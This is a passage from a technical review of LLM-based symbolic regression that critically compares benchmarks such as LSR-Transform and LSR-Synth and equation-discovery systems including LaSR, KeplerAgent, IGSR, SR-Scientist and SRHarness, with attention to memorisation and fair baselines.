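The baseline without data did badly everywhere, so most of these problems can't be solved by reciting an answer. However, GPT-4o-mini found the right form for eight LSR-Transform problems without data, even though the problems Llama could solve that way had been excluded.

PySR's results also suggest that knowledge of the original equations matters on LSR-Transform. PySR fitted 57% of those problems to within 10%, more than any LLM-based system, but found the right form for only 8%. LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini fitted 40% and found the right form for 32%. On LSR-Synth, the same system fitted about half of the problems but found the right form for only about 14%. So a good fit from LLM-SR usually comes with the right form when the equation is a rearranged textbook law, but much less often when it contains an invented term. We would expect this if the LLM often recalls the original law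 and rearranges it. But part of the difference may arise because most LSR-Synth problems use data from a single simulated run, which several different forms can fit.

### How far the scores have moved

Later systems have much better numeric accuracy on LSR-Synth. In *A-SR*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which one LLM alternates between proposing, analysing, simplifying and reviewing equations. They used Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the original tests, to compare it with other systems. The table shows numeric accuracy at 1%, averaged over the four subjects for LSR-Synth.

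| System | LSR-Transform | LSR-Synth |
|---|---|---|
| Direct generation by the LLM | 34% | 8% |
| LLM-SR | 34% | 24% |
| Deliberate Evolution | 36% | 26% |
| A-SR | 41% | 48% |

These rows are comparable with one another, although A-SR's figures average its results on the training and validation data. They are also roughly comparable with the 63.6% that Xia and colleagues' SR-Scientist reached on LSR-Synth with GPT-OSS-120B, because both papers discard the worst 5% of predictions. But Xia's team used a far larger model and counted every problem equally instead of averaging over subjects.

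These numbers aren't comparable with the original 31.5%, which measures symbolic accuracy, or with the original numeric scores, which used a looser 10% tolerance but required every test point to meet it. With Llama 3.1 8B, the original baseline without data succeeded on 2% of the LSR-Transform problems, whereas direct generation by the same model reaches 34% in the table above. The scoring rule probably explains some of that difference, and the number of attempts may explain more.

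There is much less evidence of progress on the equation's form. Under the judging method that Xia and colleagues used, SR-Scientist found the right form only slightly more often than LLM-SR, even though its equations fit the data better.

### What the remedies leave open

Rearranging an equation prevents the model from reciting the standard version. But current models that remember the energy formula can easily solve it for the mass with one line of algebra. Zhao and colleagues' results are consistent with this concern. On LSR-Transform, direct generation with Llama did as well as LLM-SR's full search. With another small model, Qwen3 4B, direct generation reached 24% and LLM-SR reached 26%. These results could also mean that LLM-SR searches poorly with these models, since Qwen's direct answers came close to LLM-SR on LSR-Synth too. Shojaee and colleagues present their benchmark as preventing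 trivial memorisation. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) says that it reduces the risk, which seems more accurate.

Some rearrangements also produce odd problems. An engineer might well want to know what mass will store a given energy, but solving the same formula for the driving frequency gives ω = √(4E/(m·x²) − ω₀²), which Shojaee and colleagues admit has no intuitive physical meaning. A system could fail to find an equation like this and still be useful for questions that scientists ask.

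Invented terms are a better safeguard, because no textbook contains the whole equation. They aren't entirely independent of what LLMs know, though. GPT-4o both wrote the terms and judged their novelty, so at least one LLM readily proposes such terms. The 36 chemistry equations use only seven invented terms, one per equation, and sin(log(A + 1)) appears in eight of the equations. With so few terms, it is also possible to search without an LLM, as the fixed-dictionary results in the previous section showed. The equations have been public since 2025, so a newer model may have seen them in training.

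The invented terms in LSR-Synth may also be unrealistic. A chemist has no particular reason to expect sin(log(A + 1)) in a reaction rate, for example. When a real law departs from the textbook, the cause is usually physical, such as a second reaction or a limit on supply, and knowledge of chemistry can help identify it. On LSR-Synth, that knowledge helps with the standard terms but may lead the model away from the invented one. A low score therefore shows that the system has difficulty finding an arbitrary term from data, which is only part of what a scientist would need it to do.

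Another option is to use real but obscure equations. Makke and Chawla, in *Phy-SRBench*, draw theirs from high-energy physics and argue that LLMs have not necessarily memorised equations from such a specialised field. This avoids artificial terms, but a model may still have been trained on papers that contain these equations, so they would need their own recall test.

Anonymous variables remove the easiest cue, but a model may still recognise a famous system from its structure. ODEBench includes the Lorenz equations, a well-known example of chaos:

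dx₀/dt = 10(x₁ − x₀)

dx₁/dt = 28x₀ − x₀x₂ − x₁

dx₂/dt = x₀x₁ − (8/3)x₂

If a search has already found the first equation in a system with three variables, a model could plausibly fill in the other two from memory, even if the variables have anonymous names.

The stronger objection to hiding names is that scientists know what they have measured. Someone studying a falling object would reasonably start from gravity and drag. Using such knowledge is the main advantage that LLMs were supposed to have over PySR. A test without names measures how well a model works from numbers alone, so it probably underestimates how useful the model would be in a laboratory. A test that includes names and uses familiar equations probably overestimates this, because a model can get full credit by recalling the equation.

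Running the same system with and without names, on both familiar and invented equations, would help separate recall from the use of background knowledge. On invented equations, names can only help through background knowledge. If they help much more on familiar equations of similar difficulty, recall is the likely reason. Existing results cover parts of this design, but with different models and problems. Abhyankar's team hid the names of familiar systems, and Shojaee's team hid those of invented ones. NewtonBench offers a more direct test by altering known laws. It keeps the names and most of the physics but changes the formula, so background knowledge still helps but the textbook answer is wrong.

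## Can a language model steer a conventional search instead of writing the equation?

When an LLM writes whole equations, the optimiser can test only the forms the LLM proposes, which tend to be familiar. In four other systems, a conventional method such as genetic programming or linear regression builds and fits the equation, and the LLM influences what that method searches. The LLM may suggest a change to a formula, choose which operations to allow, or propose single terms. Its knowledge can still help, but the final form depends more on the data.

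### Hints in words for genetic programming

Grayeli, Sehgal and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library*, modified PySR so that an LLM makes a small share of the changes to its formulas. Their system, LaSR, keeps a library of *concepts*, which are short statements in words about what good formulas have in common. Each round has three steps:

1. PySR evolves its formulas as usual, but with a small probability p, the LLM carries out a mutation or a crossover in place of the random one. Its prompt contains the formulas to change, the variable names, the permitted operations and a few recent concepts.
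2. The LLM compares some of the best formulas with some of the worst and writes new concepts about what makes the good ones good.
3. The LLM combines older concepts into new ones. All of these enter the library, because LaSR has no direct way to score a concept.

The formula for the electric field of a dipole contains sin θ and cos θ. In the search for it, an early concept linked the sines in good formulas to periodic phenomena, which could lead the LLM to add a sine when it mutates a formula. A later concept was that good formulas balance multiplication, division and trigonometric functions. That is true of a great many physics formulas, so it gives little guidance.

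The team tested LaSR on the 100 Feynman equations with a little noise added. LaSR recovered 72 exactly and PySR recovered 59, but LaSR's total combines four settings run in sequence, each applied only to the equations that the earlier ones had missed. The first setting, with Llama 3 8B and p = 1%, solved 67. (The paper's introduction gives 66 for LaSR.) PySR solved 62 when allowed up to 10 hours per equation. A fairer estimate of the gain is therefore five to eight equations. PySR's author, Miles Cranmer, was on the team, so the baseline is unlikely to have been badly configured.

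Each round involves about 60,000 operations, so even a 1% chance of calling the LLM at each one leads to some 24,000 calls and nearly 25 million tokens per equation over 40 rounds. LLM-SRBench set a limit of 1,000 calls per problem, which may help explain why LaSR did worse there, finding the right form more often than LLM-SR only on the materials problems.

The Feynman equations are in textbooks, so Grayeli and colleagues also generated 41 artificial equations with meaningless variable names. LaSR's average R² on them was 0.913, and PySR's was 0.070. But they had chosen these equations because PySR fitted them badly in an earlier run, so PySR was almost certain to do badly again. A fair test would use equations chosen without looking at either program's results.

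On the Feynman equations, removing the variable names made LaSR clearly worse, while removing the concept library slowed it down. Vague user hints based on the title of the relevant chapter sped it up.

The team also used LaSR to look for a formula that predicts a language model's test score. It found

score = A / (training steps / B)^shots + E

where "shots" is the number of worked examples in the prompt. With three constants, its mean squared error was 0.03598, against 0.03610 for an established five-constant formula. The uncertainty on both figures is about 0.003, so the two are indistinguishable. The new formula also has an implausible consequence. With no examples in the prompt, the exponent is zero, so the predicted score is A + E however long the model has trained.

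### Author, judge or controller

*Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* compares three roles for the same LLM, GPT-5.1:

- As *equation author*, the LLM writes skeletons and a least-squares routine fits them.
- As *candidate decider*, it plans a search, PySR generates and fits the formulas, and the LLM judges which ones to keep.
- As *search controller*, it plans the search in the same way, but fixed numerical rules decide which formulas to keep. This version is called LLM-PySR.

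A plan lists up to five input variables, the operations PySR may use, and a limit on the depth of the formula tree. It can also define new variables, such as the ratio of two old ones. Before PySR runs, the software removes invalid items, checks units where they are known, and limits how far the plan departs from the best earlier one. After several rounds without progress, it moves the plan back towards that earlier one. A second LLM call comments on the resulting formulas, and a third turns the results into advice for the next plan. The process runs for at most ten rounds.

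The table gives averages over 74 Feynman equations.

| Method | Predictions within 10% | NMSE | LLM tokens per equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search controller (LLM-PySR) | 95.8% | 0.034 | 91,000 |
| Candidate decider | 95.2% | 0.030 | 103,000 |
| Equation author | 89.2% | 0.387 | 450,000 |
| PySR alone | 92.2% | 0.104 | none |
| LLM-SR | 89.2% | 0.051 | 2,208,000 |
| DrSR | 66.5% | 0.169 | 2,835,000 |

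The saving in tokens is large because a plan is much shorter than hundreds of equations written as programs. The accuracy figures are less conclusive. Results vary so much between equations that most of these averages have a standard error of two or three percentage points. The controller and the decider are therefore indistinguishable, and the controller's lead over PySR is small. The published settings also give PySR only one run of 200 iterations, while the controller could use up to ten runs of 100 to 500 iterations each, so some of the controller's lead may come from the extra searching.

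The supplement lists the formulas that each method found, and they raise doubts about the test. For Coulomb's law, F = q₁q₂/(4πεr²), the formula 0.0796·q₁ scored 100%, where 0.0796 is 1/(4π). The other charge, the distance and ε must have been fixed at 1, which left only a straight line to fit. Some columns also seem to have the wrong variable names. Where the true formula was 2U(1 − cos(kd)), several methods found 2 − 2cos U, so the column labelled U must have contained k or d. Wrong names would mislead an LLM that reasons from them, which is likely to hurt a method in which the LLM writes the equation more than it hurts PySR.

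The seven harder tasks include LLM-SR's two oscillators, its bacteria problem and its aluminium problem. The equation author and the two full LLM systems did very well on familiar structures and on Oscillation 1, but failed badly on the bacteria and aluminium problems. The decider did poorly on Oscillation 2, apparently because the LLM could not reliably choose between similar formulas whose errors differed only slightly. The controller did well across the set. The paper attributes the LLM-written equations' successes to memorised patterns. Oscillation 1 was an invented equation, but it has been public since 2024, so GPT-5.1 may have seen it. Seven tasks are too few to rank the roles with confidence. The failure on bacteria contrasts with Shojaee and colleagues' results, in which that problem was LLM-SR's clearest success.

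The paper also analyses the risk in letting an LLM restrict a search. The amount by which the chosen formula's error exceeds the lowest achievable error is, roughly, at most

pruning bias + estimation error + search error

*Pruning bias* is the error of the best formula that the plan allows minus the error of the best formula without the plan. Estimation error comes from having limited data, and search error comes from stopping the search early. A plan reduces search error by leaving fewer formulas to search. If a formula has ten operations, cutting the options for each one from ten to five leaves about a thousandth as many combinations. But if the plan leaves out an operation the law needs, the search cannot find the law, just as SINDy cannot find Kepler's law if its dictionary lacks a^1.5.

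On real data from 124 lithium-ion batteries, LLM-PySR produced a formula for the number of charging cycles N that a battery lasts:

log₁₀ N = 3.208 − 9.535d + 4.475·|0.0411 − d|

Here d measures how far the battery's discharge curve shifts between cycles 10 and 100. The predicted lifetime falls steeply until d reaches 0.0411 and more gently after that. The formula had an R² of 0.83 on 40 batteries that LLM-PySR had not used. The formula is short and easy to check, but the search began with statistics that people had extracted from the discharge curves.

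### Finding symmetries before searching

KeplerAgent, the system in *Think like a Scientist*, looks for structure in the data before it searches for an equation. An LLM can choose to run Python code to explore the data, have another LLM describe a plot, or test for symmetries. It then sets up a search with PySR or PySINDy, a software package for SINDy.

A *symmetry* is a change that leaves the law the same. In a system with rotation symmetry, turning the state (x, y) by some angle turns its rate of change by the same angle. This restricts the possible equations. Consider the linear pair

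dx/dt = ax + by

dy/dt = cx + dy

where a, b, c and d are constants. Rotation symmetry requires d = a and c = −b, so only two constants remain to be fitted. With a dictionary of all terms up to cubic, the two equations have 20 coefficients between them, and the symmetry reduces these to four free constants.

To find a symmetry, the tool first trains a small neural network f to predict the rates of change from the state. It then looks for a matrix A such that

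J(x)·A·x ≈ A·f(x)

across the data, where x is now the whole state and J(x) contains the derivatives of f. For a rotation in two dimensions, A has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), or any multiple of them. PySINDy can use A directly as a constraint.

The LLM can instead give PySR a template. If x₃ seems to have a separate effect, the template can be f(x₁, x₂) + g(x₃), and PySR then searches for f and g.

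One published run used noisy data from a reaction-diffusion system, in which two quantities react and spread through space. PySINDy's first attempt had an average relative error of 70%. The symmetry tool then returned a matrix with the rows (0, −0.678) and (0.680, 0). The LLM identified this as an approximate rotation and gave PySINDy the exact rotation. The error fell to 15.6%, and both equations now had the right form.

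The agent kept going because its instructions set a target of 0.1%. The noise made that target impossible to reach, but the agent had never measured the noise. It raised the maximum degree of the polynomials, got the same equations back, and made similar attempts until it reached its limit of ten rounds.

The main test covered ten systems with two equations each. For the noisy version, the team added random errors to the state, usually 1% of each variable's standard deviation, and estimated the rates of change from the noisy values.

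| Method | Right form, clean data | Right form, noisy data | NMSE, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5.89 |
| LLM-SR | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 4.80 |
| KeplerAgent | 15 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.15 |

KeplerAgent clearly did best, especially with noise, but the comparison doesn't show how much the LLM contributed. Four of the ten systems contain only polynomial terms up to cubic, and a fifth adds second derivatives in space. The default settings of KeplerAgent's PySINDy tool already cover all these terms, but the paper doesn't report the obvious baseline of running PySINDy without the LLM. KeplerAgent could also analyse both equations of a system together, whereas PySR and LLM-SR had to treat them separately.

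Equations with the right form did not always give good long-range predictions. When the team simulated the equations found from clean data to the end of the test period, the average NMSE was 1.65 for KeplerAgent and 1.56 for PySR. With noisy data, it was 0.33 for KeplerAgent and 2.80 for PySR. A few very bad simulations can dominate such averages.

On LSR-Transform, the rearranged Feynman equations, one run of KeplerAgent with GPT-4o-mini had a symbolic accuracy of 35.1%, compared with 37.8% for PySR alone. The best of three KeplerAgent runs reached 42.3%, but the team chose that run by its error on the test data, which makes the figure somewhat optimistic. A single run was faster than PySR, taking about four minutes per problem instead of about 40.

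PySR's score of 37.8% is surprising because Shojaee and colleagues reported only 8% for it on the same problems. Different search settings and a different LLM judge could both have contributed to the gap. If the higher score is more accurate, knowledge of the original equations matters less on LSR-Transform than it seemed from the 8% score.

### Proposing terms and measuring their influence

Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression (IGSR) gives the LLM more control over the form, but only one piece at a time. In the system that Saveliev and colleagues built, the LLM proposes terms for a weighted sum, and each term's influence decides whether it stays. For term j, the influence is

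Δⱼ = MSE₋ⱼ − MSE

where MSE is the full equation's error on held-out data and MSE₋ⱼ is the error without term j, with the other weights left as they were.

For example, suppose the true law is y = 3x + x², and a fit to noisy data gives y = 2.9x + x² + 0.1x³. The held-out points are noise-free, at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

| Term removed | Remaining equation | Mean squared error | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
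| None | 2.9x + x² + 0.1x³ | 0.144 | |
| x | x² + 0.1x³ | 14.18 | 14.04 |
| x² | 2.9x + 0.1x³ | 6.94 | 6.80 |
| x³ | 2.9x + x² | 0.02 | −0.12 |

The cubic term has a negative influence, so removing it improves the predictions. With a limit of two terms, IGSR would keep x and x² and refit their weights.

Skipping the refit reduces the computation needed for the score, but the score can be misleading when two terms are nearly the same. Suppose z is almost equal to x and the fit is 11x − 10z, which is close to x. Removing z leaves 11x, which fits badly, so z appears indispensable, even though a refit would reduce the weight of x to about 1. IGSR still found the true signals in the team's tests with strongly related terms, but scoring whole sets of terms works better than scoring them one by one.

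The LLM proposes about ten terms in the first round and five in each later one. IGSR organises the rounds as a tree in which each equation can have several successors. To decide which branch to extend, it picks the one with the highest value of

Q + √2·√(ln N / n)

where Q is the branch's average score (the negative of the held-out error), n is the number of visits to the branch, and N is the number of visits to its parent. The second part favours branches that IGSR has rarely tried. Because Q is a raw error, the balance between the two parts depends on the units of the data, as it does in LLM-SR's sampling rule.

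Saveliev's team ran IGSR on the 128 LSR-Synth problems with GPT-4o-mini. Every method was allowed 300,000 tokens per run, only about 1% of what LaSR used per equation in its own Feynman tests. IGSR's lead was mainly in prediction. It had the best average rank for in-range error, 1.35, compared with 3.71 for LLM-SR and 5.53 for LaSR. The ranks for symbolic accuracy were much closer, at 1.17 for IGSR and 1.29 for LLM-SR. Ranks this close to 1 for every method imply many ties, probably because most methods failed on most problems.

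The comparison also included a version of IGSR in which a second LLM uses the influence scores to select which terms to keep. It ranked worse for in-range error, at 2.41, and practically the same for symbolic accuracy. Together with the decider's failure on Oscillation 2, this suggests that using an LLM to judge terms adds little when a numerical score is available.

On five of six biological and medical datasets, IGSR had the lowest error of the methods that produce readable equations. One dataset simulates a lung tumour under chemotherapy and radiotherapy, so the true equations are known. In 12 of 25 runs, IGSR found six of the seven terms in these equations. No run found the seventh, whose effect was very small. In the other 13 runs, it approximated the tumour's growth term, x·log x, with terms such as √x and log x.

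On the same dataset, the average NMSE rose from 0.0008 to 0.29 when the team replaced influence scores with an LLM that was given only the overall error. It rose to 0.63 without the tree search. Both larger averages have uncertainties greater than the averages, so a few very bad runs probably account for much of the difference. IGSR also led to a hypothesis about gene transcription that the team tested in the laboratory.

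### What happens to a bad suggestion

| System | What the LLM provides | What chooses the form | What fits the constants | What limits a bad suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaSR | Concepts and about 1% of the changes to formulas | PySR's selection | PySR | Poor formulas die out, and newer concepts displace old ones |
| LLM-PySR | Variables, operations and maximum depth | PySR and fixed numerical rules | PySR | Checks on each plan and a return towards the best earlier one |
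| KeplerAgent | Choice of tools, dictionary, symmetry or template | PySINDy or PySR, with the LLM choosing the final result | PySINDy or PySR | The reported error, which may prompt a different setup |
| IGSR | Individual terms | Ranking by influence | Least squares | Removal of terms with little influence |

In LaSR and IGSR, the LLM adds candidates to a search. A bad candidate wastes some computation and may temporarily displace a better one, but the data can eliminate it. However, IGSR can never use a term that the LLM doesn't propose. Its default version also can't adjust constants inside a term, so the LLM has to guess the 0.3 in exp(−0.3t) correctly. A variant fits such constants too.

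In LLM-PySR and KeplerAgent, the LLM also rules out candidates. This saves more time when the LLM is right, but a wrong restriction can exclude the true law. Both systems can lift the restriction in a later round if the error stays high. They are less likely to lift it when a wrong formula already fits well, as the cubic did for the sine between 0 and 1.

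## What is gained when the model runs the whole investigation or is trained for it?

KeplerAgent chooses which tool to run next, but PySR or PySINDy still searches for the equations. Other systems let the LLM run the whole investigation with a general programming tool. Such an *agent* writes code, reads the output and decides what to do next, often over hundreds of turns. LLM-SR, by contrast, follows the same steps in every round.

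### A problem that a fixed loop handles badly

BPG18, one of the LSR-Synth problems, is about a population P that grows at the rate

dP/dt = P·(a + bP + c·sin ωt)

where ω is about 0.776. An LLM can easily propose this form, which is ordinary limited growth plus a seasonal effect, but the frequency ω is hard to fit. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticEvolve*, found that their optimiser settled on a wrong frequency when it started from its default values. The NMSE was then between 0.93 and 0.97, so a search guided by the score would throw the correct equation away.

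An agent can deal with the frequency separately and leave a, b and c to linear regression, as SAGE-Fit does. The agents in AgenticEvolve wrote a script that tried one frequency after another, ran the regression each time and refined the best result. They then submitted the equation with the frequency filled in. This takes little computation, because steps of about 0.1 are small enough for one of the trial frequencies to fall close enough to the best one for refinement to reach it.

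AgenticEvolve runs three agents in parallel, and each may run up to ten scripts before it submits an equation for scoring. To measure what the scripts contribute, the team built a version whose agents could only submit equations and read their scores. On BPG18, one agent in this restricted version also found the frequency, but it did so by submitting repeated guesses, from its 54th submission to its 107th.

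The team compared five systems on 12 LSR-Synth problems, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in every system that had an LLM. They counted an equation's form as correct if it matched the true form apart from the constants, or if it only added terms too small to matter.

| System | Within 0.1% out of range | Right form | LLM requests | LLM cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticEvolve | 12 | 11 | 4,939 | $6.54 |
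| AgenticEvolve without scripts | 8 | 6 | 7,809 | $12.12 |
| SR-Scientist | 8 | 6 | 5,496 | $6.59 |
| LLM-SR | 3 | 3 | 12,000 | $111.34 |
| PySR | 1 | 1 | none | none |

With scripts to analyse the data, AgenticEvolve found nearly twice as many equations of the right form at half the cost. But each system was run only once on each problem, and analysing the data doesn't guarantee success. SR-Scientist also analyses data, and it did no better than AgenticEvolve without scripts. On each of two problems, SR-Scientist made nearly a thousand analysis calls but evaluated only two distinct equations.

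These problems are also unusually clear, because Peng and colleagues chose ones in which dropping any term and refitting the rest leaves an NMSE above 0.001. SR-Scientist found the right form on half of them, compared with 7% or 8% in its developers' tests on all of LSR-Synth. The newer LLM and a different way of judging answers probably explain part of that gap, but some true terms in LSR-Synth may be too small to detect. In the three materials problems, temperature and strain rise together in every row (T = 273 + 500ε), so no method could separate their effects. The team judged those answers against a version of the law written in strain alone.

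### SR-Scientist's tools and its store of attempts

SR-Scientist (Xia and colleagues, ICLR 2026) gives one agent two tools. The data analyser lets the agent run any code on the training data, for example to compute averages or examine residuals. The equation evaluator takes a skeleton, fits its constants with BFGS and returns the error. The agent can also submit an equation with constants it has worked out itself. The agent doesn't draw plots, because the LLMs in the main tests could read only text.

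A run has up to 40 rounds of up to 25 turns each. Each round starts a new conversation, since an LLM can process only a limited amount of text at once. To carry results over, the software stores every equation with its error and shows the agent the best three at the start of the next round. The software also sets a target for the average relative error, initially 0.1%, and lowers it whenever the agent meets it. Within a round, the agent decides what to compute, which equations to try and in what order.

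The software stops the whole run after 40 rounds or once the error falls below 0.0001%. AgenticEvolve leaves more of the decision to stop to its agents, and 33 of the 36 agents in the test above stopped on their own after at most 21 submissions. A poorly chosen error target can worsen results. When Xia's team started SR-Scientist with a target of 0.01%, the share of problems solved to within 1% fell from 64% to 52%.

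The table shows that share by subject, as percentages, for SR-Scientist and then for LLM-SR with the same LLM.

| LLM | Materials | Chemistry | Biology | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75 / 64 | 81 / 22 | 67 / 11 | 41 / 22 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 87 / 80 | 41 / 36 | 50 / 31 | 34 / 29 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 81 / 61 | 45 / 31 | 40 / 18 | 36 / 36 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63 / 71 | 49 / 29 | 35 / 22 | 30 / 22 |
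| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 81 / 29 | 22 / 31 | 22 / 15 | 18 / 22 |

Physics is the hardest subject for most of the models. Its oscillator equations have three inputs (time, position and velocity), while those in the other subjects have two.

Xia and colleagues report that SR-Scientist beat earlier methods overall by 6 to 35 percentage points with four of the five models. Their table gives margins of 8 to 35 points over LLM-SR. The 35-point margin comes only from GPT-OSS-120B, with which LLM-SR did worse than with the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B. With the other three models the margin is 8 to 12 points, and all of these scores are below that of the fixed-dictionary search.

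### What the analysis and the store contribute

Xia's team removed parts of SR-Scientist and measured accuracy at 1% again.

| Version | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 63.6% | 49.1% | 48.3% |
| No data analyser | 35.7% | 41.1% | 46.5% |
| No store of past equations | 57.4% | 35.7% | 37.2% |
| Random equations from the store, not the best | 58.1% | 26.4% | 42.0% |

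GPT-OSS-120B depends mostly on the analyser, and the other two models depend more on the store. This fits how they work. Qwen and GLM used about 80% of their calls to score equations, and their analysis was mostly summary statistics. The GPT-OSS models more often wrote code to study the residuals, and GPT-OSS-120B also tended to work out constants itself. Without the analyser, Qwen scored the same as it did under LLM-SR, so choosing its own steps helped only when it could also look at the data.

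With the total number of LLM calls held at about 1,000, accuracy rose clearly as the limit on turns per round increased from 10 to 25, then levelled off or fell slightly. Beyond 25 turns, starting a new conversation from the best equations worked better than continuing the same one.

### Training by reward

The LLMs in these tests had learned from general text and code, without specific practice at equation discovery, so Xia's team trained several of them with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and its weights change to make successful behaviour more likely. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote familiar and invented terms for 1,024 practice problems on the same four topics as LSR-Synth, and two of the researchers independently checked for overlap with the test.

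The reward depends on s, the average relative error (in percent) of the best equation in an attempt:

R = (log 100 − log s) / (log 100 − log 0.1)

The reward is 0 for an error of 100% or more, and each tenfold drop in error adds one third, up to the full reward of 1 at an error of 0.1% or less. Most attempts at a hard problem earn something, so the model can learn from partial progress. Training with a reward that rose in steps gave slightly lower accuracy, 37% compared with 41%.

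The model attempts each problem eight times. The training algorithm, GRPO, then makes the steps in attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those in the other attempts less likely. The reward does not depend on the equation's form. For example, if the true law is sin x for x between 0 and 1, the approximation x − x³/6 has an average error of about 0.18% and earns a reward of 0.91.

| LLM | LLM-SR | SR-Scientist | SR-Scientist after training |
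|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.5% | 15.5% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.9% | 18.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.5% | 29.5% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24.6% | 32.3% | 40.9% |

Training raised accuracy at 1% by 5 to 10 points. The two smallest models still did worse as trained agents than untrained in LLM-SR's fixed loop, so an agent's freedom helps only if the model is good enough to use it. The gains may not carry over to other kinds of equation, because the practice problems cover the same topics as the test problems and were built the same way.

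*SymbolicLM* (2026) starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns from worked answers instead of rewards. This raised Qwen3-8B's R² on the PhysSymbArena collection from 0.02, hardly better than predicting the average, to 0.76, and its numeric accuracy from 1% to 44%. Reinforcement learning with rewards for physical and symbolic correctness then improved exact recovery by 11.33%. Here too, the training and test problems come from the same collection.

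A third approach, used in *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization*, updates the LLM's weights during the search for a particular equation. The feedback combines numerical results with physical constraints and a penalty on individual fragments of a formula. The model adapts to the system under study, but each new dataset requires more training, and the method only works with models whose weights can be changed.

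### Tuning the instructions instead of the model

An agent's behaviour also depends on its *harness*, the prompts, tools and control software around the LLM. In *Learning to Design SR Solvers*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tune the harness automatically without changing the model's weights. Their system, HarnessSR, gives the LLM five roles: analyst, planner, diagnoser, repairer and a synthesizer that merges results. The planner writes instructions for a search tool such as PySR, including which variables and operations to use.

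Five settings determine the workflow, such as the number of parallel searches (one to five) and the number of repair rounds (none to three). They allow at most 200 valid combinations. The tuning has three stages:

1. HarnessSR finds three good prompts for each role, using simple workflows.
2. It searches for the best combinations of workflow and prompts, then adjusts the prompts to suit.
3. An LLM reads records of failed searches and looks for specific faults, such as a diagnosis that did not change the next plan. A second LLM call rewrites the prompts, and HarnessSR keeps the new version only if it scores higher.

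With Qwen3.6-35B, HarnessSR's accuracy at 1% on LSR-Synth rose from 5.4% before tuning to 27.9%, 43.4% and then 65.4%. The low starting point makes this gain look more impressive than it is, because PySR alone solved 32.8% of the same problems. If the untuned system was also running PySR, its plans must have restricted the search badly. PySR alone is the better baseline, and the tuned system roughly doubled PySR's accuracy. But HarnessSR took 3.7 minutes per problem and PySR took 13 seconds, so a fair test would let PySR search for longer.

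With Qwen3-Coder-30B, HarnessSR reached 57.4%, while SR-Scientist reached 40.9% after reinforcement learning. HarnessSR can also call a complete search program, which SR-Scientist lacks, so the comparison doesn't show that tuning prompts works better than training weights.

After tuning, HarnessSR needed an average of 23 LLM calls per problem, about 6% of SR-Scientist's number. The tuning took 4,728 runs. If those runs also averaged 23 calls, the tuning used about 109,000 calls, and HarnessSR would have to be used on roughly 300 new problems to save that many relative to SR-Scientist. HarnessSR therefore suits a group with many similar datasets better than a scientist with only one.

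### SRHarness and the effect of hiding names

A group at Tsinghua University took a different approach with SRHarness, released in October 2026. It prescribes no search strategy, but gives the agent better support for whatever strategy it chooses. The Chinese technology outlet known in English as Synced describes three parts in 机器之心's *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026):

- A common set of tools for analysing data, fitting constants, searching for formulas and scoring candidates.
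- A permanent record of every candidate formula with its error, complexity and origin. The record exists outside the conversation, so the agent can return to an old candidate after many turns.
- Software that tracks each line of search, lets the agent continue, branch, restart or end it, and recovers from crashes without losing the best result.

The main test used LSR-Transform, a set of 111 rearranged Feynman equations. The group also made an anonymised version without the scientific background or the meanings of the variables. They used Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, as a comparison. The table gives symbolic accuracy.

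| System | Standard problems | Anonymised problems |
|---|---|---|
| SRHarness, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93.69% | 72.97% |
| SR-Scientist | 62.16% | 39.64% |
| Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | – | 20.72% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | – | 68.47% |

Hiding the names cost SRHarness 23 of its 104 correct equations and SR-Scientist 25 of its 69. Recall is one likely reason. Xia's team had left LSR-Transform out of their own tests because nearly half the problems reached a very small error in SR-Scientist's first round, which they took as a possible sign of memorisation. (A first round can include 25 turns of data analysis, so the speed alone doesn't prove it.)

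But names also help a model that has memorised nothing, as they did with the invented oscillator equation, so recall may not explain the whole drop. A few points may also be due to chance, since the complete SRHarness scored between 73% and 79% in different tests on the anonymised set.

SRHarness found 104 equations with variable names and 81 without them, and the 81 are better evidence of search. PySR, which never uses variable names, scored 37.8% on the standard problems in KeplerAgent's tests. If the judging was similar, SR-Scientist without names does only about as well as PySR, and SRHarness does much better than both.

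It is less clear which part of SRHarness produces its lead over Codex. Replacing the tools with a plain code executor lowered accuracy from 79% to 68%. Showing the agent only the best formula, or restarting too often, lowered it from 74% to 67%. Each reduced version still scored more than three times as high as Codex with DeepSeek. Codex may have stopped sooner or tried fewer equations, in which case some of the gap comes from the amount of searching rather than from SRHarness's design.

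### Stronger models and special software

Replacing DeepSeek with GPT-5.5 raised Codex's accuracy on the anonymised problems by 48 points, while keeping DeepSeek and replacing Codex with SRHarness raised accuracy by 52. A better general model and better specialised software therefore had about the same effect here. The Tsinghua group also ran Codex with the newer GPT-6 Astra on LSR-Synth. According to 机器之心, SRHarness with the cheaper DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came close to that result, scoring 95.5% in range and 92.4% out of range.

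So a strong enough model apparently doesn't need special software on these benchmarks, and the software's main advantage is that it lets a cheap model get similar results. Testing GPT-6 Astra inside SRHarness would show whether the software still helps the best models. General agents don't always do well, though. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), agents wrote their own programs for solving LSR-Synth, and the best program ranked around the middle of the published results.

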